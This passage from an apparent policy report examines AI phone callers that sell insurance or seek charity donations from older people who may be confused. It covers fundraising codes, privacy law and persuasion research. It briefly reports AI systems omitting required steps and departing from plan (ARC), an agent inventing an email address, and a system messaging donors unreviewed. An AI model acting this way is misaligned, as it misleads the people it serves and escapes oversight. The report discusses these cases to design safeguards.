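Margaret's case is harder, because she wants to buy but cannot say what she would pay. If the company refuses, she could be uninsured when a pipe bursts. But it does not have to sell her optional insurance that afternoon, and declining does not mean it has judged that she lacks capacity. She can still buy the insurance later, with the letter in front of her or a human to explain it.

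The balance is different when the person already depends on the service. If Margaret rings to pay an overdue water bill, blocking the payment could lead to late fees and debt letters. Operators should restrict new commitments much more readily than repairs, cancellations or payments already owed. They should not make people pass a test of understanding before they can stop paying for something.

Anyone who disputes a refusal should be able to reach a human with the authority to reverse it. The AI caller should also give an honest reason for refusing that doesn't label the person. For example, "I'm not sure I explained this well enough" is true and gives them something to respond to.

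### Why the limits belong in software

An operator can instruct the model not to take payment from anyone who seems confused, but the model may not follow that instruction reliably. It would have to detect the confusion and apply the instruction at every turn, while it is also instructed to sell. If it complied on 99% of turns and its lapses were independent, it would have only a 74% chance of completing a thirty-turn call without a lapse. Models can also recognise a risk and still reply unsafely.

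When a conversation is pleasant, it can be hard to notice that an AI caller has left something out. Viranda and colleagues checked 449 transcripts to see whether ARC had delivered the required parts of each session. In its two kinds of health check-in, ARC delivered about nine in ten of the parts drawn from established assessments, but in sessions on physical wellness it delivered only 54% of the equivalent parts. In the wellness sessions, the share of ARC's turns that departed from the plan rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two-thirds of the way through, though the labels for these departures were less reliable. Participants still rated ARC favourably.

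ARC used a speech-to-speech model from December 2024, and a newer one might omit less. The participants had fairly good everyday memory and thinking, so the study does not show how well ARC would work for people with dementia. Viranda and colleagues suggest keeping a record of what the system has completed, separate from the model's instructions. An operator could track protective steps this way, with a separate program recording whether the AI caller has stated the price and whether the person has explained it back.

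Switching off the payment tool is safer still. A language model can take a payment only by sending a request to another program, which can reject it whatever the model has said. At Fairmead, the tool could be off at the start of every call and become available only when the separate checking program has recorded a correct explanation of the price and no unresolved flag. If the checking program crashed, the tool would stay off. After a refusal, only a human would be able to switch it back on, so neither the model nor a persuasive relative could get round the limit.

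AI-Care, by Yadav and colleagues, uses a similar design for calendars and to-do lists. The assistant can read records of medicines and allergies but can't change them. Before it changes anything else, a program checks the complete action against permissions and safety rules, and every change goes into a log that carers can review. Four people with mild to moderate dementia completed simple tasks with it. That result is encouraging, but four people are far too few to show how often the safeguards fail.

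Even with the payment tool disabled, the model could still tell Margaret that she is insured, write down her card number or direct her to a website where she can pay. The operator therefore needs to block card numbers from transcripts and recordings, and treat any agreement as void unless it went through the approved tool. The dialling program should likewise enforce the limit on repeat calls. The tool that transfers a call to a human should stay available throughout, even when every sales tool is off.

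## Asking for donations

A charity's AI caller needs the same protective steps as a water company's, but its mistakes are harder to spot afterwards. Someone who buys poor insurance may find out when a pipe bursts and the insurer won't pay. A donor receives nothing she can inspect, and her bank statement doesn't show whether she meant to give £20 or thought she was paying a bill. Charities also depend heavily on older donors and ask many of them for legacies, so they often call people at an age when dementia is fairly common.

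A good cause can also distort the threshold for acting on a suspicion that someone is vulnerable. If the charity counts the harm to a patient who might go without medicine, the threshold rises, just as it does when a company counts its lost commission. A charity with a better cause could then end up asking people who are more confused.

The £20 belongs to the donor until she decides to give it, and a competent donor who wants to give can still do so tomorrow. Someone who weighs all harms equally may reply that the medicine matters more than her £20, but that argument would also justify taking the money without asking her.

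### The Olive Cooke case

The case of Olive Cooke strongly influenced Britain's current fundraising rules. Cooke, who sold poppies for the Royal British Legion, a veterans' charity, died in May 2015 aged 92. She had lived with depression for several years and took her own life, according to TFN's *Olive Cooke was overwhelmed by charities demanding cash*. Two national newspapers linked her death to charity appeals before the coroner had reported, but her family rejected any link, according to UK Fundraising's *FRSB publishes interim report into fundraising practices following Olive Cooke allegations*. The prime minister asked the Fundraising Standards Board, the self-regulator at the time, to investigate.

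The Fundraising Standards Board's *FRSB Investigation into Charity Fundraising Practices instigated by Mrs Olive Cooke’s case* (2016) uses replies from 1,442 organisations. Of these, 99 held Cooke's details and 88 had received money from her. The board estimated that these charities sent her 119 items of post in 2000 and 466 in 2014, when she received about nine a week. Cooke told a local newspaper that she received 267 charity mailings in one month, so the true total was probably about six times higher.

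Seventy of the 99 charities had obtained her details from someone else, such as another charity or a list broker. Twenty-four had passed them on. Of those, 21 believed they had her permission, almost always because she had not objected. Only 14 put an opt-out box in every letter.

The inquiry did not find that charities caused Cooke's death. Her family told the board that they did not hold charities responsible, but that the number of appeals had distressed her. The board also did not find that most charities had written to her excessively, since the average was 5.8 items a year. It focused on post because the family said this had upset her most, so the case is weak evidence about telephone calls.

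No single charity could see how many requests Cooke received in total, and cheap AI calls could make this problem worse. In 2014, 76 of the charities were writing to her. If each had phoned her four times a year instead, she would have received 304 calls a year, nearly six a week. At the prices CallSphere (2026) quotes, each charity would have spent $1.60 a year on AI calls to her. Using volunteers would have cost each charity $80 to $120, giving it a good reason to call fewer people.

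In the three weeks after the news of her death, the board received 384 complaints about fundraising. About 35% concerned approaches to elderly or vulnerable people, and 7% came from people who felt pressured on the telephone. The profession's code had allowed "reasonable persuasion". The revised code removed that phrase, banned undue pressure and the sale of donors' data, and required callers to hang up when asked. MPs called charities that had allowed such methods "incompetent or willfully blind" (Lister, 2016, *Charities who allowed scandalous fundraising methods 'incompetent or willfully blind'*).

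A new body, the Fundraising Regulator, took over in July 2016. Its Fundraising Preference Service lets people stop direct marketing from charities. An Act passed the same year requires charities with an income above £1 million to report how they protect vulnerable people from poor fundraising. The Fundraising Regulator's *Charities Act 2016 analysis* (2019) found that these reports often lacked detail.

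In May 2016 the former Fundraising Standards Board (FRSB) ruled that GoGen, a fundraising agency, and four national charities had breached the standards for calls, according to UK Fundraising's *FRSB rules that GoGen and four national charities breached telephone fundraising standards* (2016). The board recommended that charities' contracts with agencies set out how the charity will monitor the agency's conduct. A charity that buys calls from an AI vendor needs the same clause in its contract.

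### What the British code requires

The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It is not law, but the regulator investigates complaints and usually publishes its findings when a charity has broken the code. These rules matter most for an AI caller:

| Rule | Current wording | What it means on an AI call |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2 | "not putting undue pressure on a person to donate" | No guilt, false deadlines or arguing with a refusal |
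| 1.2.4 | "You must not take advantage of mistakes made by a donor" | If she says "fifty" after offering "fifteen", check |
| 5.2.2 | No taking advantage of "trust, lack of knowledge, apparent need for care and support" | No using her loneliness to get a gift |
| 5.2.3 | No accepting a gift if "you know, or have reason to believe" that she cannot make an informed decision | Refuse, even if she insists |
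| 5.2.3 | Return a gift if she "could not make an informed decision at the time of the donation" | Keep enough evidence to find out |
| 8.3.3 | "be clear that you are going to ask for financial support" | No friendly chat that turns into an appeal |
| 8.3.4 | "not asking for a financial contribution more than three times in a single call" | Count a smaller suggested amount as another request |

The duty to refuse and return some gifts is older than the Cooke case. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising issued guidance on it in 2014, after the old board ruled on a complaint about several large donations to the PDSA, a veterinary charity. The institute's published version of *Treating donors fairly* quotes the 2019 code, which asked fundraisers to consider donors who may "need extra care and support to make an informed decision", and the current code keeps that wording.

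Charities may otherwise refuse or return gifts only in exceptional circumstances, and they must document the decision. The trustees must decide themselves or set a policy for others to follow. An AI caller must therefore follow written rules on when to refuse a gift, which the trustees need to approve before the first call. Without those rules, staff may later have no authority to defend what the caller did.

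Under the code, fundraisers should be alert to signs that a donor lacks capacity, but they need not assess every donor. The code sets no numerical threshold for "reason to believe". In the invented example of 10,000 calls, a single flag was correct 31% of the time. One flag is probably too weak to count as reason to believe that a donor cannot decide, but it still justifies ending the request for money.

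In guidance from January 2026, the Fundraising Regulator distinguishes the ability to make an informed decision from mental capacity. Someone who lacks the capacity to decide about a gift cannot make an informed decision about it, but a person with full capacity may also be unable to make one if the charity explained the gift badly. An AI caller that explains the difference between a single gift and a monthly one too quickly can leave anyone unable to make an informed decision.

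Capacity also depends on the size of the decision, so a donor may be able to decide about giving £10 but not £10,000. The regulator adds that some donors may see a charity as having special authority or deserving special trust. A donor who would hang up on a double-glazing company may listen politely to a hospice, so staying on the line is even weaker evidence of interest than on a sales call.

The Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising* holds the charity accountable for everything its AI produces, even when a contractor runs it. The regulator recommends a small trial that doesn't involve real donors, with a report to the trustees, and asks charities to monitor and audit "telephone voicebots". It doesn't require charities to disclose their use of AI in every case, but expects them to be more open when donors are more likely to be misled. Few uses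 of AI are more likely to mislead donors than a lifelike voice on the telephone, so the charity should disclose on every call that the caller is an AI. UK Fundraising's *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too* reports that in September 2026 the regulator told companies that sell AI to charities to reflect the guidance as well.

### The American rules

US federal law focuses on who is calling and whether the appeal is truthful. According to the FTC's *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?*, the Telemarketing Sales Rule does not cover charities that make their own calls, but since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 it has covered for-profit companies that call on their behalf. A charity using its own AI caller seems to fall outside this rule, while a vendor paid to make the calls probably falls within it. Separate rules apply to artificial voices.

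Paid callers must promptly name the charity and say that they are asking for a donation, and they may call only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., according to the FTC's *The Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2014). They may call people on the national do-not-call register, but they must follow the rules on requests to stop calls for a particular charity, according to the FTC's *Complying with the Telemarketing Sales Rule*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they may not "misrepresent, directly or by implication" details such as the charity's mission, the purpose of the gift, whether it is tax deductible, or how much of it will reach the charity.

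Many states also require charities to register before they ask residents for money, and some specify what fundraisers must disclose. At least one state requires fundraisers to disclose, before they accept any money, who is responsible for the appeal and whether anyone is paid for it, according to Labyrinth's *Professional Fundraiser Disclosures*. Georgia requires fundraisers to give the charity's name and location when asking for money, and some other states require a statement that registration does not imply the state's endorsement, according to Start Early's *Fundraising Disclosure*. Harbor Compliance's *Charitable Disclosures* notes that some states add further duties for telephone appeals and paid fundraisers.

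The statement about endorsement corrects a misunderstanding that a confused donor could easily have. But hearing an address, a disclaimer and a note about tax one after another may leave her unsure what the call is about. The AI caller should give the required information in short sentences, then pause before asking for money.

Professional codes add some protection. The Association of Fundraising Professionals, the main American body for fundraisers, bars its members from taking a percentage of what they raise. The Donor Bill of Rights, which it helped to write, entitles donors to know whether the person asking is a volunteer, an employee or a hired solicitor. An AI caller is none of these, so the spirit of the document requires it to say that it is a machine. An AI vendor paid per gift would have the same incentive that the ban on percentages is meant to remove.

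These American rules do little to protect a donor who doesn't understand the disclosures she hears. Her family might recover a gift by proving in court that she lacked mental capacity, but few families would sue over $50. A US charity can protect such donors by making the British rule on refusing and returning gifts its own policy.

### AI fundraisers in use

The AI fundraisers with the best-documented results work in writing, not by live voice.

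| AI fundraiser | How it reaches donors | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| Givzey, summer 2024 test | Text and email | $3,400 from 119 donors |
| Givzey, October 2024 to July 2025 | Text, email and prepared video | $2 million for 50 institutions |
| Givzey, total by 2026 | Text, email, video avatars and robot-written notes | More than $20 million |
| AI Village, 2025 | Websites, social media and online chat | $1,984 |
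| AI Village, 2026 | Websites and social media | $510 |

Givzey is an American company that sells "autonomous fundraisers" to universities, hospitals and charities. Each has a name and a computer-generated face and writes to about 1,000 donors. In the first trials, donors had to opt in and were told the fundraiser was not a real person, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money* (2024). Givzey hoped to offer live conversation by the end of 2024, but the fundraisers still did not hold live video discussions in August 2025, according to The Chronicle's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025).

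Staff supervised the system less as they grew more confident. In 2024 Givzey's founder, Adam Martel, said fundraisers reviewed the messages. A year later a manager at the Illinois Institute of Technology told the Chronicle that she did not approve them in advance. She had "a moment of panic" when the system texted a video to all its donors before she had seen it. The video was fine. A manager has even less chance to step in during a live call.

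Martel also said that people aged 50 to 70 engaged most, although he had expected younger donors to. This gives charities a reason to plan for older donors from the start, but it is weak evidence about people in their eighties.

According to Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*, about 43% of the donors the company engaged gave more than in the previous year, and one in five of those tripled their gift. The company gives no comparison with similar donors who heard from humans or from nobody, so these figures do not show how much of the rise the AI caused. A tripled gift may come from a delighted graduate or from someone who has forgotten what she usually gives, and the charity will count both as successes.

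Givzey reports that only 0.1% of donors opt out, but this is poor evidence that donors are comfortable, as the Cooke case shows. Of the 99 charities that held Cooke's details, only five said she had asked them to stop.

The AI Village is a public experiment in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue a goal together. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that in 2025 they spent about two hours a day for 30 days raising money, and collected $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The most capable agent set up a donation page, posted on Twitter and sent a press release. It also drafted a thank-you message to donors and made up an email address to send it to.

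Better models raised only $510 in 2026. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes this mainly to a loss of interest among human spectators, who had given most of the donations the year before. Spectators could no longer join the agents' chat, and the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. The drop therefore shows little about the models' ability to persuade, and neither run shows what would happen if an AI phoned someone and asked for money.

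### What persuades people to give

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments on written appeals, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six short social media posts for cancer charities, some by humans and some by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

In the first experiment, the average AI-written post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human-written post received 12.7%. The human writers were students and graduates trained in behavioural science. In the second, the human writers were ordinary Americans competing for a $10 prize, and the AI's posts averaged 13.3% to their 10.5%. The AI's advantage per post was 0.15 of a cent in the first experiment and 0.28 of a cent in the second. It might disappear against professional fundraisers, whom the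 researchers did not test, or when donors are giving from their own savings.

Tailoring a post to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion gave no clear advantage over a general appeal in the first experiment but raised donations in the second. Posts tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than correctly tailored ones. An AI caller that guesses from a woman's voice that she is old and religious may therefore offend her without raising any more money.

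An AI that can reply to objections may be able to do more than single posts suggest. In Hackenburg and colleagues' written conversations, where the AI could reply, it raised more money than professional canvassers. On the telephone, though, it could not supply information as quickly as it did in writing.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) examined 1,017 typed conversations in which one human tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings to Save the Children. Three language models labelled the persuaders' 10,600 messages using a list of 41 strategies, such as guilt, fear or an appeal to shared values.

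People gave in 32.7% of the conversations where the persuader used guilt and in 56.0% of the rest. The average gift was $0.67 with guilt and $2.34 without it. In one conversation that used guilt, the persuader mentioned starving children and then asked, "Don't you want to help stop that?" By contrast, people gave in 72.2% of the conversations that used reciprocity, such as an offer to match the gift, and in 52.2% of those without it.

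These differences do not prove that guilt puts people off, because persuaders may turn to guilt after someone has refused, and offer to match a gift when someone already sounds willing. The three models' labels for guilt also often differed, although the gap was about 23 percentage points with each model's labels. The broad type of strategy explained very little about who gave, and the other person's mood and interest during the conversation were better predictors.

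A charity that bans guilt from its AI calls therefore probably gives up little money. It should be careful with reciprocity because that probably does raise donations. An AI has no money of its own, so it must not offer to match a gift. A lonely woman who has enjoyed ten minutes of attention may also feel that she owes the caller something.

Less is known about whether donors give less when they know that an AI is asking. Caffier and colleagues did not tell participants who had written the posts. In Givzey's 2024 test, donors knew about the AI and made 13 gifts, though some people at one college declined to deal with it. Because the test had no similar group who did not know, we cannot tell whether disclosure raises or lowers donations. But people can still give after disclosure, so a charity has little excuse for hiding that an AI is asking.

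### Whether an AI should ask by telephone at all

Supporters of AI fundraising say it can reach donors whom nobody contacts. Martel estimates that human fundraisers manage relationships with only 10% to 20% of donors. William & Mary, an American university that uses his system, had more than 30,000 donors in a year and meaningful contact with about 10,000. Cheaper fundraising also leaves more money for the cause. These are reasons to keep in touch with donors, which a charity can do by letter, by email or by calling without asking for anything.

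Many fundraisers object to using AI because people give to people. UK Fundraising's *AI and fundraising* replies that an AI agent, like a letter, is a tool acting on behalf of people. The comparison works for a donor who understands that the caller is a tool. But unlike a letter, an AI caller can ask a donor about her grandchildren, and a donor who mistakes the friendly caller for a person who cares about her may give to please that person.

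Hilborn Charity eNews' *The Return of Voice* argues that AI "cannot respond empathetically to grief" or feel the change in tone that signals uncertainty. This overstates the limits on detection, since some speech models can recognise emotion when prompted. It describes their behaviour better, because they often fail to act on the emotion they recognise. Human fundraisers miss these signs too, and some work to targets that discourage them from looking. A charity could measure whether an AI caller misses more signs than human fundraisers in a call centre do, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

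Nathan Chappell, a critic of AI fundraising, worries more that bots will be skilled at persuasion than that they will be clumsy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a bot trained on everything known about psychology would not distinguish asking for money from manipulating someone. A charity can forbid particular tactics and check transcripts for them. If it adjusts its AI caller based on money raised, it should also count complaints, cancelled gifts and gifts from people who did not understand what they were agreeing to.

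The technology consultant Afua Bruce doubts that such tools can "fail safely". But safe failure is easier to define for fundraising than for most other calls. If anything goes wrong, the charity takes no money. A donor loses almost nothing if her gift is delayed by a few days, whereas a delayed insurance policy can leave someone uninsured.

As a compromise, an AI caller can thank a donor, tell her what her last gift paid for, and ask whether she would like a form or a call from a human. The College of Charleston planned something similar, with an AI that arranges appointments for student callers. The charity would lose some gifts from people who never return the form, and after an earthquake it may need money sooner than forms can arrive by post. But until someone has tested AI callers with vulnerable donors, the case for taking money during the call is weak.

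### When to stop, refuse and return

Some of the rules below are stricter than the British code. They are meant for calls where the trustees have approved the rules, the donor has agreed to automated calls, and the caller has said that it is a computer.

| What happens | What the charity does |
|---|---|
| She says "not just now, dear" | Stops asking, thanks her and ends the call |
| She mentions that her husband died last month | Drops the appeal and offers sympathy |
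| She then says she wants to give £30 to the hospice that nursed him | Offers a form or a human colleague |
| After two explanations, she thinks the gift pays her water bill | Refuses it and confirms that she owes nothing |
| She usually gives £10 and now offers £1,000 | Takes nothing until a human has spoken to her |
| Her son complains that she gave £50 to a donkey sanctuary | Asks her, and keeps the gift if she understood it |
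| Her attorney shows that she could not understand the gift when she made it | Returns it and cancels any regular payment |

The AI caller should ask for a donation only once. The code allows up to three requests, but someone who finds it hard to refuse may give in at the third. The caller may mention another amount only if the donor asks about one. If the donor shows any sign of confusion, distress, money trouble or prompting by someone else, the caller should stop asking for the rest of the call, even if the donor later sounds better. Stopping does the donor no harm, so a weak suspicion is enough reason to do it. A charity that also makes wellness calls should never ask for money on them, because the person may come to feel that the companionship depends on the gift.

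Before the AI caller accepts a gift, the donor should be able to explain in her own words who will receive the money, how much she is giving and whether the payment repeats. She should also know that she will get nothing in return. A donor who expects a prize or quicker hospital treatment has not understood, even if she can state the amount clearly. If she still doesn't understand after two explanations, the AI caller refuses the gift, and a human can try again another day.

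Age, illness and grief are not reasons to refuse a donation. A widow may have thought about her husband's hospice every day since he died, and refusing her £30 gift could hurt her more than losing the money would. A large or unusual gift should go to a human, even if nothing else suggests confusion, because a mistake would do more harm.

The charity must return a gift if it discovers that the donor could not make an informed decision when she made it. Neither a later diagnosis of dementia nor a relative's disapproval proves this. Staff should check the record of what she said and, if she can still discuss the gift, ask her about it. If someone claims to act for her under a power of attorney, staff should confirm this with the official register. If staff find one such gift, they should also check her other recent gifts, since whatever affected that decision may have affected those.

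A refund should go to the account the donation came from, not to the relative who asked for it. For small gifts made during an AI call, the trustees could also promise a refund to anyone who asks within 14 days, without requiring proof that they were confused. The code allows refunds under a charity's own policy, but the trustees must first check that they have the legal power to give refunds. The charity should post the promise in large print, with a telephone number that a human answers.

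## What detection costs in privacy

A charity needs some record of what a donor said to judge fairly whether to return her gift. If its AI caller was also listening for signs of confusion, that record may include a guess about her memory. She never told the charity that she forgets things and may not know it herself.

People who disclose an illness choose whom to tell and how much to say. A detector takes that choice away, usually without their knowledge. The European Commission warns that people increasingly encounter emotion recognition without knowing it. Many of the guesses are also wrong. In the earlier hypothetical example of 10,000 calls, an operator that stored every flag would hold false notes about the health of 1,800 people, few of whom would know there was anything to correct.

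### When a guess counts as health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, puts health among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may not use unless a specific exception applies. Britain kept very similar rules after leaving the EU. Health data means personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal something about its state. A recording of a call about a water bill doesn't normally become health data just because a neurologist might notice something in the voice, but a program's guess that the speaker has dementia can count as health data.

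The EU's highest court has interpreted the special categories broadly. In 2022 it held that they can cover data that allow a sensitive inference, such as the published name of an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. In 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else. A file note of "possible dementia" is therefore very likely to be health data in the EU, even if it is probably wrong.

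British courts don't have to follow these rulings, which all came after the UK left the EU, but the ICO's guidance leads to much the same result. Under that guidance, an inference, however uncertain, is special-category data if an organisation draws it deliberately or intends to treat someone differently because of it. An AI caller that flags people for possible dementia and then stops selling to them meets both conditions.

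Some flags record personal data that isn't about health, such as "Her husband died in June." "Needs extra time" is less clear. If a detector set that flag because it picked up signs of possible dementia, the flag is probably still health data despite its milder wording. If the operator offers extra time to everyone and records who accepted, the note reveals much less, because people accept for many reasons.

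### Which legal grounds could allow it

An operator needs a legal ground for using any personal data, such as a legitimate interest in protecting its customers. To use health data, it must also qualify for one of a short list of exceptions.

| Exception | Where it could help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | She agrees to a note on her account | She has to understand what she is agreeing to, and can withdraw |
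| Vital interests | She has taken an overdose and is losing consciousness | She must be physically or legally unable to consent |
| Health or social care | A wellness service whose staff owe professional secrecy | It doesn't cover sales calls or appeals |
| Safeguarding people at risk (UK) | Her son seems to be threatening her | It covers neglect and physical, mental or emotional harm |
| Protecting people at economic risk (UK) | She is about to buy something she can't explain | The conditions described below |

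The last of these, in Schedule 1 to Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, fits a sales call best. It applies to adults who are less able to protect their economic well-being because of a physical or mental injury, illness or disability. The operator must need the health data to protect such a person, and there must be a substantial public interest in using it. The operator must also have one of three reasons for acting without consent: the person cannot give it, the operator cannot reasonably be expected to obtain it, or asking for it would undermine the protection. The operator also needs a written policy that explains how it complies and how long it keeps the data.

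Suppose Margaret, who thought Fairmead's pipe insurance was free, is also too confused to follow a question about her data. Fairmead has a good argument for using its suspicion to block the payment, but a weaker one for running a dementia detector on all 10,000 people it calls. Most of those people could say whether they mind, and clear prices and a day's delay would protect many confused customers without any guess about their health. This weakens the argument that Fairmead must check everyone to find the people at risk. The exception therefore justifies a brief response to something a customer has said better than it justifies routine screening.

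It also wouldn't cover a lonely or grieving customer who is otherwise well, although an operator that records only the bereavement may not need an exception. The EU has no single equivalent because the GDPR lets each country create its own exceptions for substantial public interests, so an operator has to check the law in each country it calls.

Both EU and UK law also restrict fully automated decisions that rely on health data and significantly affect someone. Delaying an optional purchase by a day probably wouldn't count as a significant effect, but cancelling a customer's existing insurance would. This is another reason to leave decisions like cancellation to a human.

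### When a voice is biometric data

Biometric data are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as fingerprints. Laws differ on whether these measurements must identify someone to count as biometric. Under the GDPR, they must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A bank that checks a customer's voice before opening her account is using biometric data, but a program that only times her pauses generally isn't. The GDPR may still protect what the program infers from those pauses, because the inference concerns her health.

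The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more widely than the GDPR does. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the Act deliberately leaves out the GDPR's wording about unique identification. Measurements of pitch or volume can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

The best-known US law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers a "voiceprint" but doesn't define the word. Before collecting one, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and obtain a written release. The person can sign the release electronically, but a spoken "yes" during a call isn't enough. The company may not sell the data, and must destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. People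 can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Since 2024, repeated collection from the same person by the same method has counted as a single violation.

A plain recording usually isn't a voiceprint, but it's unclear whether software that measures voices creates one. In 2022 a federal court let a claim proceed over an AI voice assistant at a McDonald's drive-through that allegedly extracted features such as pitch and volume. The court found that those measurements could plausibly amount to a voiceprint, but didn't decide whether they did. An operator that analyses how Illinois residents sound should get the written release first. The law exempts financial institutions, which can include insurers, if a federal privacy law already covers them. That exemption doesn't cover charities or water companies.

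### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. It separately defines biometric categorisation as using such data to sort people into groups. Both definitions matter here because an AI caller might try to detect distress, which is an emotion, or dementia, which is a health condition. The table applies the Commission's non-binding draft guidelines to an AI caller.

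| What the AI caller does | Probable position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Finds "my husband used to do this" in a transcript | Neither, since it uses words |
| Notes that the person has raised her voice | Neither, unless it uses the note to infer an emotion |
| Infers from pitch that she is distressed | Emotion recognition, high-risk |
| Infers from pauses that she may have dementia | Categorisation by health, high-risk |
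| Estimates her age from her voice | Categorisation, but not high-risk on this ground |

The first row is less certain than it looks because it relies on a comparison. The Commission's example of a system that uses no biometric data analyses typed text, whereas a transcript starts as speech. The comparison still seems sound, because a program that reads only the transcribed words has no measurements of the voice.

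Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act, and the Commission adds that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition. A detector for slurred speech is still high-risk as biometric categorisation if it uses the slurring to put people in a category such as "possible stroke", because it is then inferring their health from biometric data. The Act has an exception for categorisation that another service technically can't work without, but an AI caller can sell insurance without a dementia detector.

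Good intentions don't change the classification either. The draft guidelines list, as a high-risk example, a call-centre system that analyses customers' voices to decide when to pass an angry one to a human. The same tool may help people or exploit them depending on its instructions, and some speech models will guess a stranger's income when prompted. An operator might still reasonably object that the law burdens both uses. The European Commission also cites serious doubts about the science of emotion recognition, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations.

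Since 2 August 2026, operators have had to tell people when a system for emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is analysing them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this duty covers both live calls and later analysis of recordings. The stricter rules for high-risk systems of this kind, including human oversight, do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

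The AI Act notice doesn't have to give the purpose of the analysis, but the GDPR requires operators to explain why they use personal data. Fairmead could cover both with a sentence such as "I also listen to how you sound, in case you need more help. Is that all right?" If she says no, Fairmead should turn the detector off and continue the call with the ordinary protections.

If Fairmead's detector keeps running after a colleague takes over the call, it may start analysing the colleague's emotions too. Fisher (2026), in *Could Your Contact Center’s Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, points out that one platform often analyses both sides of a conversation. The Act has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions at work since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The operator should switch the detector off at the handover or limit it to the customer's audio.

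Britain has no equivalent of these AI Act rules, so the limits there come mainly from data protection and equality law.

### Consent to recording

Recording rules apply even if nobody analyses the voice. US federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the call consents, and that party can be the company making the call. California and about ten other states require everyone's consent, at least for some kinds of call. Californians can sue for $5,000 per violation. An operator that calls across state lines should ask everyone for consent, because someone with a Texas mobile number may now live in Los Angeles.

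A vendor's involvement can turn a lawful recording into an unlawful interception. In 2025 a federal court in California allowed a case against Google to proceed over software that transcribed customers' calls to companies such as Verizon. The court reasoned that Google could allegedly use the calls for its own purposes, which would make it more like an eavesdropper than a tape recorder. Cibelli's *AI in Contact Centers*, a marketing article from the communications company Vonage, mentions several class actions against companies that allegedly let vendors train AI on customers' recordings. An operator's contract with its vendor should forbid such training, particularly when the recordings include people with dementia.

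In Europe a recording is personal data, so the operator must have a legal ground for making it and tell people about it. Some countries go further. In Germany, for example, secretly recording a private conversation can be a crime.

A voice system can delete the audio of a call and still keep a record of what was said. ARC, the voice assistant for older adults that Viranda and colleagues tested, processed audio in memory without storing it, but kept a full transcript of each session and a summary that included "safety signals". That was reasonable in a study with volunteers and restricted access. If a sales caller kept the same records, a customer who was told "we don't keep your voice" could believe that nobody can read what she said about her late husband.

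### How a flag can be turned against someone

In the United States, companies have sold lists of people who were easy targets for fraud. Epsilon, a marketing-data company, agreed in 2021 to pay $150 million to resolve a criminal charge of conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. Over about nine years, its employees had sold data on more than 30 million consumers to people running fraudulent schemes, many aimed at older people. The fraudsters sent letters about fake prizes or personal astrology readings, and Epsilon's staff used data on people who had responded to find others who were likely to respond.

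KBM Group, another marketing company, agreed to pay $42 million in a similar case the same year. Both companies avoided a conviction by accepting agreements that postponed prosecution. Macromark, a smaller firm that brokered mailing lists, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

None of these companies needed a dementia detector, because past responses were a good enough guide to who would send money. A vulnerability flag would be a more direct guide. In the invented example, the proportion of impaired people is three times as high among those flagged as in the original call list. A thief could steal the list of flagged people, an employee could sell it, or a buyer could acquire it with a bankrupt operator's other assets.

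Companies also sold lists of people with particular health conditions long before AI callers. In 2007 The New York Times reported that the company infoUSA had advertised a list called "Suffering Seniors", which contained 4.7 million people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

The operator itself can misuse a flag. Fisher describes a bank customer who rings with a shaky voice about an unfamiliar transaction. The software labels her "frustrated" and sends her to the team that tries to stop customers leaving, when she may need the fraud team. Fisher also warns about companies using inferred emotions to decide whom to sell more to. To prevent this, an operator should share flags only with the programs and staff that protect customers, and never with those that rank sales leads.

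Flagged customers may be refused services without knowing it. If handling their calls takes longer, an operator may stop offering them its better deals. Dementia usually counts as a disability under Britain's Equality Act 2010, which also forbids treating someone worse because of a disability they are wrongly thought to have. But customers can't challenge a decision they don't know about.

A flag that marks someone as vulnerable could count against them when they apply for insurance. Medicare Advantage plans in the US must generally accept people whatever their health. Life insurers and long-term-care insurers may consider an applicant's health, and so may sellers of policies that top up ordinary Medicare if someone applies outside certain protected periods. A marketplace that sells several of these products could flag a woman because she hesitates while choosing one, then use the flag against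 her when she applies for another. The marketplace should keep the flag from anyone who assesses her applications.

Relatives may want the flag too. Suppose Joan leaves her house to one daughter, and her son argues in court that she lacked the capacity to make the will. A Fairmead note saying "possible dementia" from a month before she signed it could help him, although it was based on a five-minute call and most of the software's flags were wrong. A note that she asked twice who was calling would let the court judge the evidence itself. EU and UK data protection law won't help her, because it protects only living people and disputes over wills start after a death. While she is alive, a relative with access to her account might read a flag about suspected abuse and punish her for it.

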